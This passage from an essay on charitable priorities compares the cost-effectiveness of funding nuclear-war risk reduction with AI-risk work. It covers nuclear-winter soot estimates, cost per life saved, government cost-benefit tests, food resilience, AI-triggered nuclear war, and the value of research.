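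The MacArthur Foundation was once the largest funder of nuclear work. According to Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, it left because it no longer saw a "line of sight" to the goal it had set in 2015, which was to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. It acknowledged significant evidence that its grantees had made a difference in many areas. Its departure is therefore little evidence that more modest nuclear work would fail.

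The political outlook is a better reason for doubt. Kennedy (2026), in *Arms control, risk reduction, and the art of the possible*, sees little political will for arms control. The US and Russia say they are open to a new deal but have taken no steps towards one, and China has long declined to join talks. Experts thought six policies together would halve nuclear risk, but donors cannot secure the agreement of the three governments. Smaller measures may be feasible. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (September 2026) sets out six options for countries without nuclear weapons, chosen after interviews with specialists for their likely effect in the near to medium term.

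It is also hard to know which nuclear work helps. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, Ruhl (2023) argues that even complete disarmament could backfire if states replaced their nuclear weapons with biological ones. AI funders have similar doubts. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mainly to work on AI risk, formed a panel of outside organisations in 2026 to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. No one has measured t for either field.

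### A price per life

Ruhl tried to estimate what nuclear work achieves per dollar by assuming that a doubling of charitable spending would cut the risk by 1%. Ruhl admits that the whole calculation depends on this subjective guess. Applied to today's $45 million a year, and to the death tolls above spread evenly over a century, it gives these prices:

| Chance of a large war this century | Cost per life saved, no winter | Cost per life saved, severe winter |
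|---|---|---|
| 20% | about $4,000 | about $950 |
| 5% | about $16,000 | about $3,800 |

For comparison, Ruhl uses $3,845 per life for the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out mosquito nets. If the chance of war is 20%, nuclear work is roughly as cost-effective as the nets without a nuclear winter and four times as cost-effective with one. If the chance is 5%, nuclear work matches the nets only with the severe winter. Donors who care mostly about saving lives now and might otherwise give to global health therefore have a practical reason to follow the soot dispute, even if they never compare nuclear war with AI. These results depend heavily on the assumption that doubling the money would cut the risk by 1%. If it cut the risk by only a tenth of a percent, every cost per life in the table would be ten times higher.

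### Which work to put first

The case for putting AI first, whatever the soot models show, rests on the gap between the risk estimates. Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI is at least fifty times the nuclear risk in the worked range, so AI still comes out slightly ahead after dividing by 41 for the difference in funding. Carl Shulman, who largely takes this view, thinks concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological risks. He would judge measures to feed neutral countries in a nuclear winter by the ordinary standard of lives saved per dollar. Shulman has in the past favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear work unrelated to AI as on AI, while charitable funders as a whole now spend about 2.4% as much.

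Shulman makes an exception for any unusually effective way to prevent nuclear war, since it could beat the best health charities at saving present lives and also help future generations. But he thinks such opportunities are extremely scarce. He may be right, although the people best placed to find them have had few grants to fund the search. The AI-first position is also weaker for anyone whose estimate is nearer 3%. At that level, it depends on either a low w or a belief that extra money achieves more in AI than in nuclear work.

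Others think nuclear risk deserves comparable attention because the AI estimates are less certain than those for weapons that already exist. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use. The two groups' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 170, and track records do not help to choose between them.

But a soft estimate can still be high. Giving the worried group even a 1% chance of being right raises the sceptics' 0.12% to about 0.32%, which is higher than the nuclear risk at any value of w. The argument from softness works better when applied to tractability, because if nobody can tell whether a risk is 0.1% or 20%, they may also be unable to tell which projects reduce it. But Ruhl also describes nuclear war as a subject where experts disagree about the probability, the consequences and the remedies. Softness would favour nuclear work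 only if the remedies for nuclear risk were clearly better understood than those for AI risk, and Ruhl's account of disarmament makes that hard to claim.

Shulman and Thornley sidestep the ranking. They ask whether each kind of work passes the test that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters costing up to $400 billion over ten years. If the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, then

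0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million Americans = about 183,000 lives

The 5/9 is the minimum share of people who would die in a world of 9 billion. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is about $646 billion. The package's benefit exceeds its cost even without counting foreigners or future generations. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is 20 times the cost.

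Most of that $400 billion would pay for defences against pandemics. It includes at most about $10 billion each for the nuclear and AI measures, and both are easily worth that cost. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0016 percentage points. That reduction is 0.3% of the nuclear risk on Ord's estimate, and 0.15% of the AI risk.

The dispute over soot hardly affects this verdict. They assume that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, which would require a severe nuclear winter. Without one, a war with Russia would still kill a great many Americans. If it killed a quarter of Americans instead of five-ninths, the nuclear measures would have to remove about 0.7% of the risk instead of 0.3%. A government that considers only its own citizens therefore has less need to settle the dispute than one that also considers people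 in countries such as Nigeria or Bangladesh.

This is probably the strongest argument for doing both, but it is addressed to governments, which can fund everything that passes the test. A foundation with $10 million can't, so it needs to rank its options. Shulman and Thornley also concede that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures on their list, so the $10 billion might buy less than 0.3%.

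### Spreading the money

Ruhl recommends what the guide calls robust diversification, or favouring kinds of work that other donors have neglected for poor reasons. Ruhl found that work on what happens after the first nuclear explosion, such as preventing a small war from escalating or helping survivors recover, received at most one-thirtieth of the field's charitable money. Based on Longview's total, that would be at most about $1.5 million a year. James Acton, who co-directs nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Ruhl that even this estimate of one-thirtieth seemed too high.

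Ruhl suggests several reasons for the neglect, including that funders who want peace dislike seeming to plan for war, and that some fear preparing to survive a war would make leaders more willing to fight one. The second worry is reasonable, but past accidents and false alarms are a good argument for having a plan in case deterrence fails.

Food resilience is part of this neglected work, and it would be useful even if nuclear war produced little soot, because a very large volcanic eruption can also dim the sun and ruin harvests. A plan for moving crops, sharing stocks and keeping trade open would help in either case. Suppose a quarter of the plan's expected benefit comes from volcanic winters. If Los Alamos turned out to be entirely right, the plan would lose three-quarters of its value, while a project that helped only in nuclear winters would lose nearly all of its value.

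People who choose the same cause still disagree about what to fund. Stan Pinsent of CEARCH recommends spending the next dollar on persuading governments to prepare. He expects distributing existing food to matter more than developing new foods, because mild and moderate winters make up more of the threat than people assume. ALLFED replies that advice without research behind it could do harm, and that even modest new supplies would matter, since a 1% shortfall in output raises food prices by around 7%. Given the evidence about soot, Pinsent's emphasis on milder winters looks sensible for the next few million dollars, although ALLFED's work is hardest to replace in the extreme cases.

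A donor who is confident that one option is ten times better than another loses almost half the possible benefit by splitting money equally between them. Splitting makes most sense when the ranking of the options changes with assumptions that nobody can yet check, as it does for AI and nuclear work, and when a donor gives enough to use up a field's best opportunities. A few million dollars is enough to do that in a field that receives $45 million a year.

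### AI as a cause of nuclear war

AI could start a nuclear war in several ways, which the comparison so far leaves out by treating the two as separate dangers. Ruhl is most worried about systems that try to predict an attack before it begins. No surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power has ever happened, so developers have no real examples to train such a system on, and it might raise false alarms. The Soviet Union tried something similar without modern AI in the 1980s. Its RYaN programme combined supposed warning signs such as the amount of blood in Western blood banks.

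People also tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which could turn a close call into a launch. AI could undermine deterrence even without being part of the launch system. If it improved sensors and targeting enough for one country to find another's hidden missiles, each might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Shulman and Thornley mention the view that most nuclear risk comes from future technology of this kind.

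They favour a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. Ruhl is less sure, because well-managed AI might improve threat assessment and give leaders more time to decide. Both positions can be partly right, since a tool that checks whether a radar signal is a flock of birds is very different from one that recommends a launch. Longview Philanthropy now lists the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons as a focus of its grants.

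The overlap makes double counting easy. Suppose that, of the 20% chance of a large war, five percentage points are wars that would not happen without AI. With a severe winter, these wars add 5% × 1% = 0.05% to existential risk. If the sceptics' 0.12% for AI already includes them, the combined risk is

0.2% + 0.12% − 0.05% = 0.27%

and not the 0.32% that simple addition gives. For the worried group the same 0.05% disappears into 20%, so double counting mainly matters to people with low estimates for AI.

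It can also change the apparent ranking. If the sceptics count these wars under AI only, nuclear war accounts for 0.15% and AI for 0.12%. If they count them under nuclear war only, the figures become 0.2% and 0.07%. The two versions differ only in how these wars are labelled. Survey wording leaves room for both. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a 10% fall in population "directly caused by AI", and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a war that began with a faulty warning system would qualify.

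The soot dispute therefore affects the AI side of the comparison too. In this example, ruling out a severe winter would cut the contribution of AI-caused wars from 0.05% to 0.005%, and the sceptics' total for AI from 0.12% to about 0.075%. A donor can avoid most of these problems by asking what harm a project would prevent, whatever its cause, and counting that harm once. Judged this way, work to keep humans in control of launch decisions could appeal to both AI and nuclear funders.

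### What an answer about soot would be worth

Information is worth paying for only if it might change what someone does. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* gives an example. The charity expected a funding gap of more than $7 million after MacArthur left, so it paid for a study of the field. If the study had found that no important project was in danger, donors could have used the $7 million better elsewhere.

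The same reasoning applies to soot. This comparison uses the charitable funding figures and again assumes that extra money is equally effective in both fields. If a dollar of nuclear work is worth 1 with no nuclear winter, it is worth 10 with a severe one. On that scale, a dollar of AI work is worth about 3.6 to someone who accepts the tournament experts' 3%.

If w is 50%, the nuclear dollar is worth 5.5 on average, so this donor gives to nuclear work. Now suppose scientists settle the question first. Half the time the winter would be severe, and the donor gives to nuclear work for a value of 10. The other half, the donor switches to AI for a value of 3.6. The average is

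0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 6.8

That is 24% more than 5.5. A donor who knew the answer would do as much good with $10 million as with $12.4 million without knowing it, so they should be willing to pay up to about $2 million of the $10 million to find out.

Other donors should pay nothing to settle the dispute, because the answer wouldn't change their choice. For someone who accepts the worried group's 20% estimate, a dollar spent on AI is worth 24, more than a dollar spent on nuclear work could be, no matter how severe a nuclear winter would be. For someone who accepts the sceptics' 0.12%, it is worth about 0.15, less than a nuclear dollar even with no winter. If the US government's nuclear spending is counted, the donor with the 3% estimate should pay nothing either, since they would choose AI whichever side is right.

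Research also can't guarantee a perfect answer. Suppose donors in the middle together give $50 million a year, and a clear result would guide five years of their giving. A perfect answer would be worth 24% of that $250 million, or $60 million. If fire experiments and model comparisons had a 10% chance of producing it, the attempt would be worth up to $6 million to these donors. Every number here except the 24% is a guess, and Ruhl listed both the value of better information on nuclear winter and the chance that funding would produce it as open questions. Still, the estimate suggests that spending a few million dollars on soot research is defensible, but that spending a few hundred million would need some justification beyond the research's use to charitable donors.

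Governments might supply that justification, because the answer would also affect which nuclear work is worth doing. Ruhl proposes studying whether countries could change their weapons' yields, burst heights and targets to reduce the soot from a war without weakening deterrence. Such changes could spare billions of people far from the fighting if Robock's group is right, but would do little for them if Los Alamos is right. In that case, money for nuclear winter food plans would do more good if spent on preventing war or stopping it from spreading.
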